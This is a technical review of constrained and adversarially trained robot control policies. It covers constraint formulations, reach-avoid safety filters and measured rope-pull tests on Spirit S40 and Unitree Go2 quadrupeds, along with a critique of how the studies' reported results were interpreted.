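# Hardware tests of constrained robot policies trained against simulated adversaries

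## What a constrained policy promises and what an adversary in training adds

A control policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward function scores the result, and an optimiser adjusts the network to raise the score. For walking and flying robots, most of this training happens in a physics simulator, because a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without damage. Engineers then copy the trained network onto the real robot. If they don't train it further there, the process is called zero-shot transfer.

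To improve safety, researchers have added constraints and adversaries to this recipe. A constrained policy is trained to maximise reward while keeping a separately defined safety quantity, such as the number of steps spent in collision, within a limit. An adversary is a second policy, or an optimiser, that chooses disturbances in the simulator (pushes on the torso, gusts of wind, altered masses) to make the robot do badly or fail. Researchers combine the two in the hope that the robot will stay within its limit when it is disturbed. Only tests on real robots can settle whether it does, and interpreting those tests requires knowing what the limit was, because researchers use "constraint" for at least three different things.

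### The average budget

The usual starting point is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function. In the form that Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used for their simulated navigation tasks, the problem is:

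maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

The sums run over the steps of one episode, and E is the average over many episodes. The reward at step t is r_t. The cost c_t is 1 if the robot does something unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise. The designer picks the budget d.

Ray and colleagues argued against replacing the constraint with a reward penalty for every unsafe step, because nobody can tell before training which penalty weight corresponds to the level of safety they want. If the weight is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. A constraint's budget is expressed in units that someone can check.

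Many algorithms nonetheless use a penalty internally and adjust its weight, λ, during training. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) raise λ when the recent average cost per episode exceeds d and lower it when the cost falls below d. They prove that, as long as λ never reaches its upper cap, the long-run average of the measured cost is at most d. They note that this does not make any particular policy or episode feasible. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) give a stronger result in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method bounds the violation during training, with high probability, by the bias of the estimates plus a term that shrinks as the number of simulated episodes grows. They ran the resulting policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, and acknowledged that some of the theory's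 assumptions did not hold in the version they ran. So even in simulation, a claim that a policy "satisfies the constraint" often means only that its measured average cost is near d.

Policies that meet the same limit on that average can behave very differently. Simsir and colleagues set d = 25 with episodes of 1,000 steps, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same limit for its benchmark tasks. For example, two drones might have to stay out of a marked zone. Drone A clips the edge of the zone for 25 steps in every flight. Drone B stays out of the zone in 39 flights out of 40 but spends all 1,000 steps of the other flight inside it. Since 1,000 / 40 = 25, both drones meet the limit exactly.

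If each drone flies ten times in a laboratory, drone A enters the zone on every flight. Drone B has a 0.975^10 ≈ 78% chance of no bad flights, and a single bad flight raises its measured average to 100 steps per flight, four times the budget. Ten flights of drone B can therefore never give a measured average of 25. It would take 119 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad flight. This is the basic reason a handful of hardware trials, with its wide confidence interval, is weak evidence of whether a policy meets or exceeds an average budget.

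Some formulations discount the cost, so that later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation at step 500 carries less than a hundredth of the weight of one at the start, so a policy can meet a discounted budget and still behave badly late in a run. The budget is easier to test when the only cost is a fall and a fall ends the episode. The total cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of falling. A budget of 0.05 means that at most 5% of episodes end in a fall, which an experimenter can begin to test on a robot in an afternoon.

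### Failure sets and disturbance gains

The second thing researchers call a constraint is a failure set, which is a set of states the robot must never enter, such as lying on its side or touching a wall. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven constraint formulations, of which the joint chance constraint is closest to a typical hardware test. It requires the probability of entering the failure set at any point in the episode to stay below some small number. The chance of at least one unsafe step can be no larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so an average budget also bounds this probability. A budget of 0.05 limits it to at most 5%, but a budget of 25 gives no useful limit, because no probability exceeds 1. More generally, Mestres and colleagues point out that a suitably chosen cumulative cost can imply the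 probabilistic constraint, but the two are not equivalent.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* that CMDP methods cannot reach zero violations, because they average the danger at one state over the whole trajectory. They instead require safety at every state. They define a margin h(x) that is zero or more when state x is safe, and score a policy by the lowest margin it reaches under the worst disturbance. For a quadruped, the margin might be 40 degrees minus the tilt of the torso.

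A robot that is safe now may be unable to stay safe. A quadruped tilted at 30 degrees is inside its limit, but if it is already rotating fast enough, no motor command will stop it from tipping over. Li and colleagues use the term "robust invariant set" for the states from which some policy can stay safe indefinitely under any allowed disturbance. This set is smaller than the set of states currently inside the limit. A designer can also set up the worst-case score as a reach-avoid game, in which the robot must reach a goal while avoiding failure.

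The third meaning comes from control engineering and involves no forbidden states at all. An H-infinity bound limits how strongly a disturbance can show up in the robot's behaviour:

(Σ‖y_t‖²) / (Σ‖w_t‖²) ≤ γ² for every disturbance w

Here w_t is the disturbance at step t, y_t is some output the designer wants small, such as the error in walking speed, and γ is the allowed gain. Because the ratio compares squared quantities, doubling a push doubles the error the bound tolerates. Under a large enough push, the robot can therefore fall without breaking the bound. Some legged-robot training methods use this type of limit. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, train on a similar ratio but caution that theirs is no formal H-infinity guarantee, because they evaluate it against one learned adversary and a true H-infinity gain covers every possible disturbance.

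These differences determine what an experimenter has to record. Checking a budget requires counting violation steps over many episodes. Checking a failure set requires the safe rate, which is the fraction of trials that end without a failure. Checking an H-infinity bound requires a time series of the disturbance, so kicking the robot is not enough unless a sensor records the force of the kick.

### What the adversary adds

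Everything so far assumes that the simulator behaves like the world. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the obvious worry plainly: a policy that looks feasible in simulation may violate its constraints once deployed. The standard response is to require the limit to hold across a whole set of possible conditions. Write D for the set of disturbances under consideration, for instance every push on the torso of up to 50 N. The robust constrained problem is then:

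maximise min over w in D of E[Σ r_t] subject to max over w in D of E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

A push changes where the robot ends up after a given command, so a set of pushes amounts to a set of transition models. Theorists normally define this set, called the uncertainty set, as every model within some radius of a nominal model. *Fuz-RL* (2026) combines an uncertainty radius of this sort with a safety budget.

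The conditions that lower a robot's reward most may not be the ones that raise its cost most. A headwind may be worst for a robot that earns reward for speed, while a sideways shove knocks it over, so a policy that meets its budget in the worst headwind may still exceed it under the worst shove. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, defines the worst model as the one that lowers the reward most and checks the cost under that same model, while noting that one may pick the worst model for the cost instead. The formula above avoids this problem by taking the two worst cases separately, as Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024) do in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*.

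Finding the worst case exactly is hard. Zhang and colleagues show that a common family of step-by-step methods, which work for robust problems and constrained problems separately, do not in general work for problems that are both. They give an efficient solution with a proof only for one special kind of uncertainty set. Roboticists mostly learn the worst case instead, by training the adversary as a second network alongside the policy. Bossens's adversary starts from the nominal model and gradually makes the dynamics more adverse. Its target is the reward minus λ times the excess cost, so it puts little weight on safety when λ is small. He tested it on simulated inventory management and navigation, where it ranked in the top two algorithms on every test. Li and colleagues set up a two-player game over the safety margin. On simulated classic control tasks, they report zero violations against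 the learned adversary, while the baseline methods violated the constraint substantially.

If the adversary can no longer push the cost above d when training ends, the real robot will keep to the budget provided three conditions hold.

The guarantee holds only if the real disturbance lies in D. This condition is the easiest to break, because D is only what the designer specified in a configuration file. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the theory, describes the guarantee as the best worst-case return over the models in the uncertainty set, so it does not cover models outside that set.

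The simulator also has to be accurate apart from the disturbance. Li and colleagues note that one can treat some modelling errors as extra disturbances, for example by representing unexpected friction as an additional force at the feet. This is sensible, but it leaves less of the disturbance allowance for real pushes. If the simulator's errors use up 20 N of a 50 N allowance, the real robot is protected only against pushes of up to 30 N.

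Finally, the learned adversary must have found the worst disturbance in D, and this seems to me the weakest of the three. Li and colleagues prove that their iteration converges to the right answer when there are finitely many states and actions, but for robot-like problems they replace the exact quantities with neural networks. If the adversary misses a weakness, the training curve looks the same as it would if the policy had none. Designers can't simply make the adversary stronger. Lee and Lee describe how an unregulated adversary tends to increase its disturbances until they dominate training and the policy stops improving. Their remedy weakens the adversary's incentive to push harder, which helps the policy learn but makes it less likely that the pushes are the worst available.

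Even when all three conditions hold, the robot must start inside the robust invariant set, the states from which it can keep satisfying its constraints despite the adversary. A trial that begins with the robot already stumbling is a harder test than the theory covers.

### Disturbances outside the training set

The training bound is the largest disturbance that the simulator or adversary could apply. No guarantee holds beyond it, though the robot may well cope. Lee and Lee trained on simulated pendulums with a bounded force, then tested with a larger force and also varied the masses, which had been fixed in training. On the double pendulum, their method had the lowest cost of those compared at every force level, including the one beyond the bound, and in 8 of 9 combinations of masses. Its advantage was less pronounced on the easier single pendulum. Robustness can sometimes carry over to conditions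 outside training, but nobody can work out in advance by how much, so it is worth testing.

A disturbance can be unseen in training because of its size, such as a 70 N pull after training with at most 50 N; its kind, such as loose gravel after training against pushes; or its source, such as a human who takes over from the learned adversary. A person who never exceeds 50 N is nominally still inside D. If that person can reliably topple the robot where the learned adversary could not, either the simulator was wrong or the adversary had not found the worst case.

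Most robot policies get their robustness from a simpler method, domain randomization, which trains them across randomly drawn masses, frictions, pushes and delays with no adversary choosing them. Lee and Lee point out that its success depends on the ranges the designer picks, as does that of adversarial training. Within those ranges, randomization optimises the average over the draws, while an adversary searches for the worst one. Suppose drone B's one bad flight in 40 happened because the wind came from a particular 9-degree sector out of 360, and that wind from there always causes a bad flight. Under wind from random directions, the average cost is 25 and the policy meets its budget. An adversary that found the sector would blow from there in every flight and drive the cost to 1,000. However, an adversary can get stuck on one disturbance, while random draws keep covering the whole range,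 so randomization is a serious competitor and a fair hardware test should include it as a baseline.

The term "adversarial motion priors", common in work on legged robots, regularly causes confusion. In this method, a second network learns to tell the robot's movements from recorded reference movements, often of animals or people, and the policy earns reward for movements that are hard to tell apart from the recordings. This produces a natural-looking gait, but the method involves no disturbances, so the policy has no adversary in the sense that matters for safety.

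Three yes-or-no questions are enough to sort the hardware studies:

- Adversary in training: did a learned policy or an optimiser choose the disturbances, as opposed to random draws?
- Explicit constraint: did training hold a separately defined safety quantity to a limit, as opposed to adding a penalty for falling to the reward?
- Hardware test beyond the training bound: did a real robot face a disturbance that was unseen by size, kind or source?

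Readers can tell whether a hardware test exceeded the training bound only if the researchers published the bound and measured the real disturbance, or at least if the disturbance was plainly different in kind from those in training. An unmeasured kick may be above or below the bound.

The works above rarely combine a constraint, an adversary and a real robot. Both Li and colleagues and Bossens use an adversary and a constraint but no robot. Lee and Lee use an adversary and test beyond the training bound, but only in simulation, and their objective is a performance cost with no separate safety limit. Mestres and colleagues use an explicit constraint and two real robots, but the problem they solve has no adversary.

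## Measured pulls on quadrupeds protected by a filter trained against an adversary

A robotics group at Princeton University ran the tests that come closest to combining all three. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tied a rope to quadrupeds of two makes, pulled on it while each robot walked towards a goal, and measured the force of every pull.

The robots walked under a hand-written gait controller with a safety filter on top, which let the controller act and overrode it when the filter predicted a failure. Only the filter was learned. It was trained against an adversary, and its training objective contains no reward for walking. The robots therefore did not run a constrained policy in the strict sense, where one network learns to earn reward within a limit. Because the gait and the filter are separate, an experimenter can run the same gait with and without the filter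 and attribute the difference to the filter.

### The reach-avoid game

The constraint is a failure set made up of falls, which Nguyen and colleagues define as any part of the robot other than a foot touching the ground. A yes-or-no label gives an optimiser little information because it stays at "not fallen" until the moment of impact, so they score each state x with a safety margin g(x), like that of Li and colleagues. The margin uses the heights of twelve points on the body, which are the four knees and the eight corners of a box drawn tightly around the torso. Corners must stay at least 10 cm above the ground and knees at least 5 cm, and g is the smallest clearance above these thresholds. If the lowest corner is at 17 cm and the lowest knee at 9 cm, the clearances are 7 cm and 4 cm, so g is 4 cm. Because the thresholds are above the ground, the simulator counts a fall slightly before contact.

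Checking that g stays positive forever would take an endless simulation. The reach-avoid game avoids this by adding a target set of low, nearly motionless stances on four feet. A simple position controller can hold the robot in such a stance, so a robot that gets there without falling can stay safe from then on. A second margin, ℓ(x), is zero or more inside the target set, where the torso moves at less than 0.2 m/s and rotates at less than 10 degrees per second about each axis, the torso's corners are below 40 cm, and the robot's feet are within 5 cm of the ground.

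The controller wins the game if the robot reaches the target set without passing through the failure set. The adversary, which pushes on the torso, wins otherwise. The score of a whole trajectory is:

J = max over τ of min{ ℓ(x_τ), min over s ≤ τ of g(x_s) }

The score at each step τ is the smaller of the target margin ℓ at that step and the lowest safety margin g so far, and J is the highest of these step scores. Suppose a robot stumbles, and over four steps g is 7, 3, 1, 4 and ℓ is −6, −4, −1, 2. The step scores are −6, −4, −1 and 1, so J = 1 and the controller wins. If g had been −1 at the third step, the robot would have fallen there. The last step's score would then have been −1 despite the good final stance, and the controller would have lost.

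To act well, the controller needs to know the best score it can still force from any state. Call this V(x). It satisfies the Isaacs equation, which takes its name from Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who studied such games in the 1950s:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) } }

Here u is the motor command, d is the push, and f gives the next state. For each possible command, the adversary picks the push that leaves the robot worst off, and the controller picks the command with the best worst case. The robot can then continue with that value or, if it has already reached the target set, take ℓ(x) instead. The current safety margin g(x) caps the result, because reaching the target later cannot undo a fall. Say the robot is stumbling with g = 4 and ℓ = −3. Widening its stance leads to a value of 2 at worst, and taking another step leads to −5 at worst. Then V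 = min{4, max{−3, 2}} = 2, so the robot can still reach the target set without falling if it widens its stance now. V is a cautious estimate because the adversary picks its push after the command is chosen.

The reach-avoid set contains all states where V is zero or more. If the stance controller can hold the robot against any allowed push, every state in this set is permanently safe. Nguyen and colleagues chose the target set empirically, so the controller's ability to do this remains an assumption. The same assumption can fail for other filters. For example, the gap-jumping filter in *Winning a Won Game* (2026) only requires the quadruped to reach the far side, so the robot may fall after landing.

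### Training the controller and the adversary together

Numerical methods can solve the Isaacs equation on a grid, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten points per variable, six variables need a million grid points. The quadruped has 36 variables (position, orientation and twelve joint angles, plus the speeds of each), so its grid would need 10^36 points.

In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) replaced the grid with three neural networks. The critic estimates the value V for a given state, command and disturbance. The controller proposes commands, and the adversary proposes disturbances. Training repeats four steps:

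1. The controller and adversary play safety games in the simulator, and the program stores each state, command, disturbance and next state with its two margins.
2. The critic moves towards the right-hand side of the Isaacs equation, computed from the stored steps. A discount factor γ mixes in the score that the robot would get if the game stopped right there, which makes the learning stable.
3. The controller changes its weights to raise the critic's estimate, and the adversary changes its weights to lower it.
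4. The program plays the current controllers and adversaries against saved ones and keeps a leaderboard of the strongest.

In this type of training, a controller trained against only the latest adversary can learn to beat it and forget how to handle earlier ones. The leaderboard addresses this common problem. Nguyen and colleagues also update the adversary more often than the controller, to reflect the adversary's advantage in the game.

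ISAACS has an adversary and an explicit constraint, but Hsu and colleagues tested it only in simulation, on a race car with five state variables. They chose a system small enough that they could also compute the exact solution for comparison. Their filter computed all the states the car could reach under any allowed disturbance while following the learned controller's plan, and let the driver's action through only if every one of those states was free of collisions. With this check, the car had zero violations against the exact worst-case disturbance. The learned controller mostly worked without the check, but with no guarantee.

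For the quadruped, Nguyen and colleagues kept the same training method and limited the adversary's force to 50 N. At each step, the adversary chose the three components of the force and the three coordinates of the point where it acted. That point lay within 10 cm of the torso's centre, forwards or sideways, and no more than 5 cm above it. The simulated ground was flat.

### The game on the robot

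Computing every state that a disturbance might produce is feasible for a car described by five variables. For a walking robot, the set has to be computed mid-stride, and it has to be tight, or the filter would constantly stop the robot. Nguyen and colleagues instead simulate one future, in which the learned adversary disturbs the robot as badly as it can, and call the result a gameplay filter.

At each decision, the robot sends its estimated state to an external computer, which runs a physics simulation from that state for 300 steps, or 3 seconds. In the basic version, the hand-written gait controls the first step and the learned safety controller controls the rest, while the adversary pushes the simulated robot throughout. If the simulated robot reaches the target set without falling, the filter lets the real robot continue its gait. Otherwise, the filter switches the real robot to the fallback,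 which uses the learned safety controller outside the target set and the fixed stance controller inside it.

The computation ran on one core of a laptop processor. The robot requested a decision about 3.5 times a second, and the wireless link accounted for about 70% of the delay. A new pull can therefore act for nearly 0.3 seconds before the next decision. Control of the real robots did not use cameras, and the forward simulation always assumed flat ground, whatever the robot was standing on.

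A simpler design would skip the simulation and override the gait whenever the critic network's estimate drops below a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues used this critic filter as their main baseline. They argue for simulating the game because the simulated fallback does exactly what it would do on the robot, so if the physics is right, only the adversary's behavior is a guess. In that case, a simulated fall proves that some allowed disturbance would bring the robot down unless the filter acts, which the critic's estimate cannot prove.

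A simulated win shows only that the robot survives this adversary, and a better one might still topple it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this. They have no strong guarantee that training converges, they expect the learned adversary to be suboptimal in at least some states, and they advise against relying on the method alone where a failure would be catastrophic. In their simulations, a new adversary trained against the finished filter defeated it in nearly every game. This test showed that the third condition from earlier, that the learned adversary must have found the worst disturbance, did not hold.

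The target set also affects which errors a short simulation causes. A filter that only checks for falls within the next few steps will miss a fall that comes just after them. A reach-avoid filter, which requires the robot to reach a stable stance, will reject safe walks if the horizon is too short. In simulation, the reach-avoid filter kept a 100% safe rate with a horizon of 10 steps, although it intervened more often. At short horizons, the filter that checked only for falls did worse than the unfiltered gait.

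### Pulls on the Spirit S40

The first robot was a Spirit S40, a quadruped made by Ghost Robotics. A person pulled on a rope attached to the torso, through a force gauge that took 1,000 readings a second and gave an audible and visual alert at 80% and 100% of the 50 N bound. Nguyen and colleagues counted any force of 10 N or more as a pull, and treated pulls less than a second apart as one. Each controller made ten runs with pulls on flat ground and ten without a rope on a 2 m by 4 m course. The course had a 15-degree slope along one edge and two mounds of memory foam, 5 cm and 15 cm high.

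| Spirit S40 | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | Gait with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pulls withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Pulls withstood, up to 55 N | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Pulls withstood, above 55 N (by subtraction) | 20 of 21 | 12 of 13 | 5 of 11 |
| Lowest peak force in a failed run | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
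| Course runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to finish the course | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

This study therefore meets all three criteria. An adversary chose the disturbances in training, and an explicit failure set defined safety. The real disturbances went beyond those in training in size (pulls of up to 70.5 N in safe runs with the gameplay filter), kind (slopes and foam) and source (a person with a rope).

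The robot fell in every pull run without a filter and in three of ten with the gameplay filter. This is the most convincing comparison in the study, because only the filter changed and the difference is large. The comparison with the critic filter is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues warn that they could not reproduce identical conditions for each method, and that readers should not treat the hardware results as a fine-grained quantitative comparison.

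All three controllers withstood a larger share of the pulls above 55 N than of those below, which is odd because stronger pulls should be harder to survive. I think this is due to how the pulls are sorted into rows. A pull that grows to 70 N passes through 45 N on the way. If the robot falls at 45 N, the pull stops and counts as a failure below 55 N. If the robot stays up, the pull continues and can count as a success above 55 N. Many pulls that the robot withstood at lower forces are therefore counted only in the upper row.

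Every pull starts in the lower range, so a fairer calculation counts every pull as a test of that range. The robot fell at 55 N or less in 2 of 56 pulls with the gameplay filter, 5 of 28 with the critic filter and 4 of 16 with no filter. Among the pulls that got past 55 N, it fell in 1 of 21, 1 of 13 and 6 of 11. So most of the gameplay filter's advantage over the critic filter came from pulls near or inside the training bound. Beyond it, both filters helped, but the data don't show which was better. In its four safe runs, the robot with the critic filter withstood higher peaks, up to 80.9 N.

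Whether the constraint held inside the training bound depends on whether pulls slightly above 50 N count as inside it. Nguyen and colleagues include pulls up to 10% over the bound, so the table splits at 55 N. The lowest peak in any failed run with the gameplay filter was 52.7 N. If that peak came from the pull that toppled the robot, both falls in the lower range happened between 52.7 N and 55 N, and no pull of 50 N or less brought the robot down.

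Nguyen and colleagues argue for a stricter standard than a low average rate of falls. They point out that engineers certify an elevator for all loads up to 300 kg, not 95% of them, and that a single failure within the limit is a breach. By that standard, two falls in the lower range are either two breaches or none, depending on whether the 10% tolerance applies to the gauge or to the robot. A real robot's fall at 52.7 N after training at 50 N is also roughly what one would expect if the filter had little margin and simulator errors used up some of it.

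The rough course is a clearer case of an unseen disturbance because it doesn't depend on comparing forces. The simulator contained only flat ground, yet the robot with the gameplay filter finished all ten runs. Without the filter it fell in five of ten, which shows that the course was a real test. Training with pushes on the torso plausibly prepared the filter for uneven ground, since both tilt and jolt the body, and the filter only has to bring the robot back to a stable stance. However, the mounds were soft and the slope modest, and gravel, ice or steps might upset the robot in ways that pushes on the torso do not imitate.

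The gameplay filter also slowed the robot down. With it, the S40 took 41.2 seconds to cross the rough course, two and a half times as long as the unfiltered gait took in the runs it completed. The gameplay filter overrode the gait in 19% of time steps on the rough course and 17% during the pull runs, compared with 22% and 10% for the critic filter. During the pulls, the robot fell less often with the gameplay filter, which intervened more, so that filter's advantage may come partly from intervening more readily.

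### The Go2 and its factory controller

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the pull test on Unitree's Go2 quadruped. They retrained the filter with the same settings, except that they changed the robot model in the simulator and added the Go2's four foot-contact signals to the networks' inputs. This time the baseline was the controller that Unitree ships with the robot.

The Go2 stayed up in 8 of 10 runs with the gameplay filter and in 7 of 10 with the factory controller. It survived all five runs with each when the pulls stayed within 50 N. In the five runs with stronger pulls, it survived three with the filter and two with the factory controller. A difference of one run is no evidence that either is better. The hand-written gait without the filter fell in all ten runs, once at only 15.3 N, so the filter raised a poor gait to about the level of a commercial controller, which is a useful result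 for a layer that was not trained to walk.

The lowest force that toppled the filtered Go2 was 104.4 N, slightly more than twice the training bound, compared with 94.3 N for the factory controller. The filtered robot fell twice, at an average of 105.7 N, so the other fall must have occurred at about 107 N. In another run, the same robot withstood a peak of 215 N, so peak force alone does not determine whether it falls.

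Timing, direction and duration probably explain it. If nothing holds a 15 kg robot in place, a 200 N tug lasting 0.05 seconds changes its speed by about 0.7 m/s, while a 100 N tug lasting half a second changes it by about 3.3 m/s, so the weaker tug is far more dangerous. A pull is also worse when two feet are in the air than when all four are on the ground. Headline figures such as "four times the training bound" are therefore a weaker measure of the safety margin than they seem. In training, the adversary could apply 50 N for any length of time and change the direction of the force at every step. A person with a rope can pull harder but can't push or change direction a hundred times a second.

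For the Go2, Nguyen and colleagues list an average peak force of 23.9 N for the factory controller's successful runs. This can't be an average over its seven safe runs, because two of them went above 50 N, one of those reaching 134.7 N, and these two alone would bring the average above 26 N. The figure may be an average over individual pulls. Either way, it doesn't show how hard the person pulled in a typical run, so it doesn't help in judging whether the two controllers were treated equally.

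### The maximum-force test

In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues pulled on the S40 from the left and right, at low angles (about −6 to 23 degrees) and high angles (about 29 to 57 degrees), and recorded the largest force each policy withstood.

| Policy on the S40 | Left, low | Left, high | Right, low | Right, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low stance | 151.9 N | 173.7 N | 140.3 N | 142.6 N |
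| Learned safety controller | 100.5 N | 150.3 N | 121.6 N | 121.9 N |
| Fallback that switches between these two | 87.1 N | 61.1 N | 99.3 N | 59.1 N |
| Hand-written gait | 83.2 N | 96.9 N | 82.8 N | 59 N |
| Reach-avoid training with random disturbances | 46.4 N | 43 N | 57.2 N | 72.1 N |

The last row shows the domain randomization baseline, which learned the same reach-avoid task. It gave way at 43 N when pulled from the left, below the 50 N bound. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that random draws have trouble finding the worst case, and that the problem grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the disturbance. Their reasoning is sound, because if a dangerous push needs each of the six numbers to fall in a particular fifth of its range, only one random draw in 5^6 = 15,625 will hit it. An adversary can move towards it step by step.

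But the randomized baseline is suspiciously weak. At three of the four angles it did worse than the hand-written gait, which has no safety training and which any reasonable safety policy should beat. A better-tuned randomized policy might have come much closer to the adversarial one. The table therefore supports the claim that randomization can fail badly at this task, but it doesn't show how the two compare when both are well tuned.

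The fixed stance withstood about 19 N to 51 N more force than the learned safety controller from every angle, though Nguyen and colleagues describe the two as comparable. According to a footnote to the table, some entries are only lower bounds because the policy moved the robot in the direction of the pull and the experimenters could not apply a larger force in ten attempts. A learned controller that steps is more likely to do this than a fixed stance, so the real gap may be smaller.

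The stance's strength makes sense, because a robot crouching still on four feet is hard to pull over, even without a neural network. But the robot can't walk in this stance, and the stance only works if the robot is already standing in roughly the right position. The learned controller has to get a walking, stumbling robot into that position, and pulling on a robot that is already standing doesn't measure this well. Two other kinds of learned policy failed before anyone pulled. One was trained with a sparse reward of +1 in the target set and −1 for a fall, and the other with an adversary but no target set to reach. Both overreacted and flipped the robot over. These hardware failures are good evidence for giving the robot somewhere safe to go as well as something to avoid.

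Nguyen and colleagues write that the learned controller can withstand 150 N from all directions. The table shows 150.3 N at one angle and between 100.5 N and 121.9 N at the other three. According to a footnote, these values are lower bounds, but a lower bound of 100.5 N does not show that the robot can withstand 150 N. The measurements support a claim of about 100 N from every angle tested, which is still twice the training bound.

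The row for the switching fallback also conflicts with the caption's claim that the fallback outperforms the gait. From the left at a high angle, the fallback withstood 61.1 N and the gait 96.9 N. At all four angles, the fallback is also weaker than both of the controllers it switches between. Either these entries are lower bounds, or switching unsettles the robot. The second possibility deserves a separate test, since the gameplay filter uses the switching version to protect the robot.

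The largest force a robot withstands also does not show how reliably it stays upright. The hand-written gait withstood 83 N from one side in this test, yet it fell in all ten of the earlier pull runs, where the peak force averaged 56.5 N. The smallest force that has toppled the robot matters more to someone standing next to it. For the gameplay filter on the S40, that force is about 53 N, a third of the reported maximum.

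### MAGICS

The adversary is the weak point of this approach, and a later paper from the same group, *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tries to train a better one. When three networks learn at the same time, their training can cycle. If the controller learns to brace against pushes from the right, the adversary switches to the left, the controller forgets how to handle pushes from the right, and the adversary switches back. *MAGICS* makes two changes to prevent this. The adversary learns at a faster rate than the controller, so that it stays close to its best response to the controller. The critic also accounts for how both of them will respond when it changes its estimate, whereas earlier methods treated them as fixed.

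Wang and colleagues prove that, with these changes, training converges to a local minimax equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. At such a point, small changes to the adversary don't make it more harmful, and small changes to the controller don't help against an adversary that responds well. This is a stronger guarantee than ISAACS could offer, but it is only local, so an attack very different from anything the adversary has tried may still defeat the controller. Each training step of the full method also takes about 10.5 times as long as an ordinary step of the learning algorithm they use on the robot. An approximation reduces this to about 1.8 times, but it departs from the exact calculation in the proof.

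On a simulated pendulum task, the MAGICS controller won between 67% and 79% of its games against three adversaries, while the baseline controller won between 53% and 60%. Each figure comes from five sets of 100 games.

The hardware evidence is much more limited. Wang and colleagues trained one policy with MAGICS and one with ISAACS for the Go2, each for 1.5 million steps with pulls of up to 50 N. They ran both inside a safety filter while a person pulled on the robot from different angles with varying force. With the MAGICS policy, the robot stayed up for the whole 25-second test, in which the pull peaked above 120 N. With the ISAACS policy, it fell under a pull that peaked below 120 N. They show the force over time for each policy but don't report the number of trials.

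The study meets the same three criteria as *Gameplay Filters*, with a measured force of more than twice the training bound, but the two studies differ in how much their results can support. This one shows that a Go2 with this policy can survive such a pull. Wang and colleagues conclude that their policies consistently outperform the previous best method, but one run of each method can't show that. The two robots also did not face the same pulls, since a person can't repeat a 25-second sequence exactly.

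The earlier Go2 results show that this objection matters in practice. With the gameplay filter, whose networks came from ISAACS-style training, a Go2 fell at 104.4 N in one run and withstood 215 N in another. With the factory controller, it fell at 94.3 N and withstood 134.7 N. A Go2 running either controller may therefore fall or stay up under a pull of around 120 N, so two equally good policies might easily produce one survival and one fall.

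Wang and colleagues ran both policies inside a value-based filter, which uses the critic and does not simulate a game, so the result also does not show an improvement over the gameplay filter. On the S40, the robot fell more often with that kind of filter than with the gameplay filter. The obvious next experiment is to put a MAGICS adversary into the gameplay filter and repeat the ten-run pull test with a force gauge. A stronger adversary would make each simulated win more trustworthy.

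Later work has used the method without repeating that test. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses MAGICS to train a safety filter for each player in contests between robots, such as a touchdown game with 62 observed quantities and 12 motor commands. This suggests that the training method is practical for other projects, but it adds no trials to the pull data. The three papers that built the method are not independent checks on each other, because Duy Nguyen and Jaime Fisac co-wrote all three. The protocol would be cheap to copy, since it needs only a rope, a force gauge, a Go2 and a factory controller as the baseline. A laboratory with no stake in the filter could run a hundred pulls in a few days, at forces chosen in advance and in random order, and that would do more to settle the comparison than another training algorithm would.

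## Quadrupeds facing human opponents, gaps and unknown obstacles

Pulling a robot's torso with a rope and a force gauge tests one kind of disturbance and measures it in newtons. Robots also fail when a person steps into their path, when they land badly, or when the floor turns slippery just before a wall. Researchers have tested Unitree quadrupeds in all of these situations. A feint or a patch of oil has no size in newtons to compare with a training bound of 50 N, so these results depend heavily on how many trials the researchers ran and what they counted.

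### A touchdown game against a person

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, from September 2026, Ruihan Wu, Rui Yang and colleagues had a Go2 play a game against a human. The attacker has to reach a line before time runs out, and the defender has to stop the attacker. The robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, and these events make up its failure set. In simulation, a collision counts against whichever player was closing in faster on the other.

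Their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), trains in two stages. In the first, the adversarial algorithm MAGICS trains a safety filter by having the robot try only to avoid failure while an adversary, playing the opponent, tries only to cause it. In the second, Wu and colleagues train a new network, the task policy, and place the finished filter between it and the simulated robot. The task policy earns +1 for a touchdown and −1 when the opponent scores, plus a temporary bonus that helps it learn to walk. Its opponent is the other player's current policy or, in about a third of the simulations, an earlier saved version. The real robot uses the same filter.

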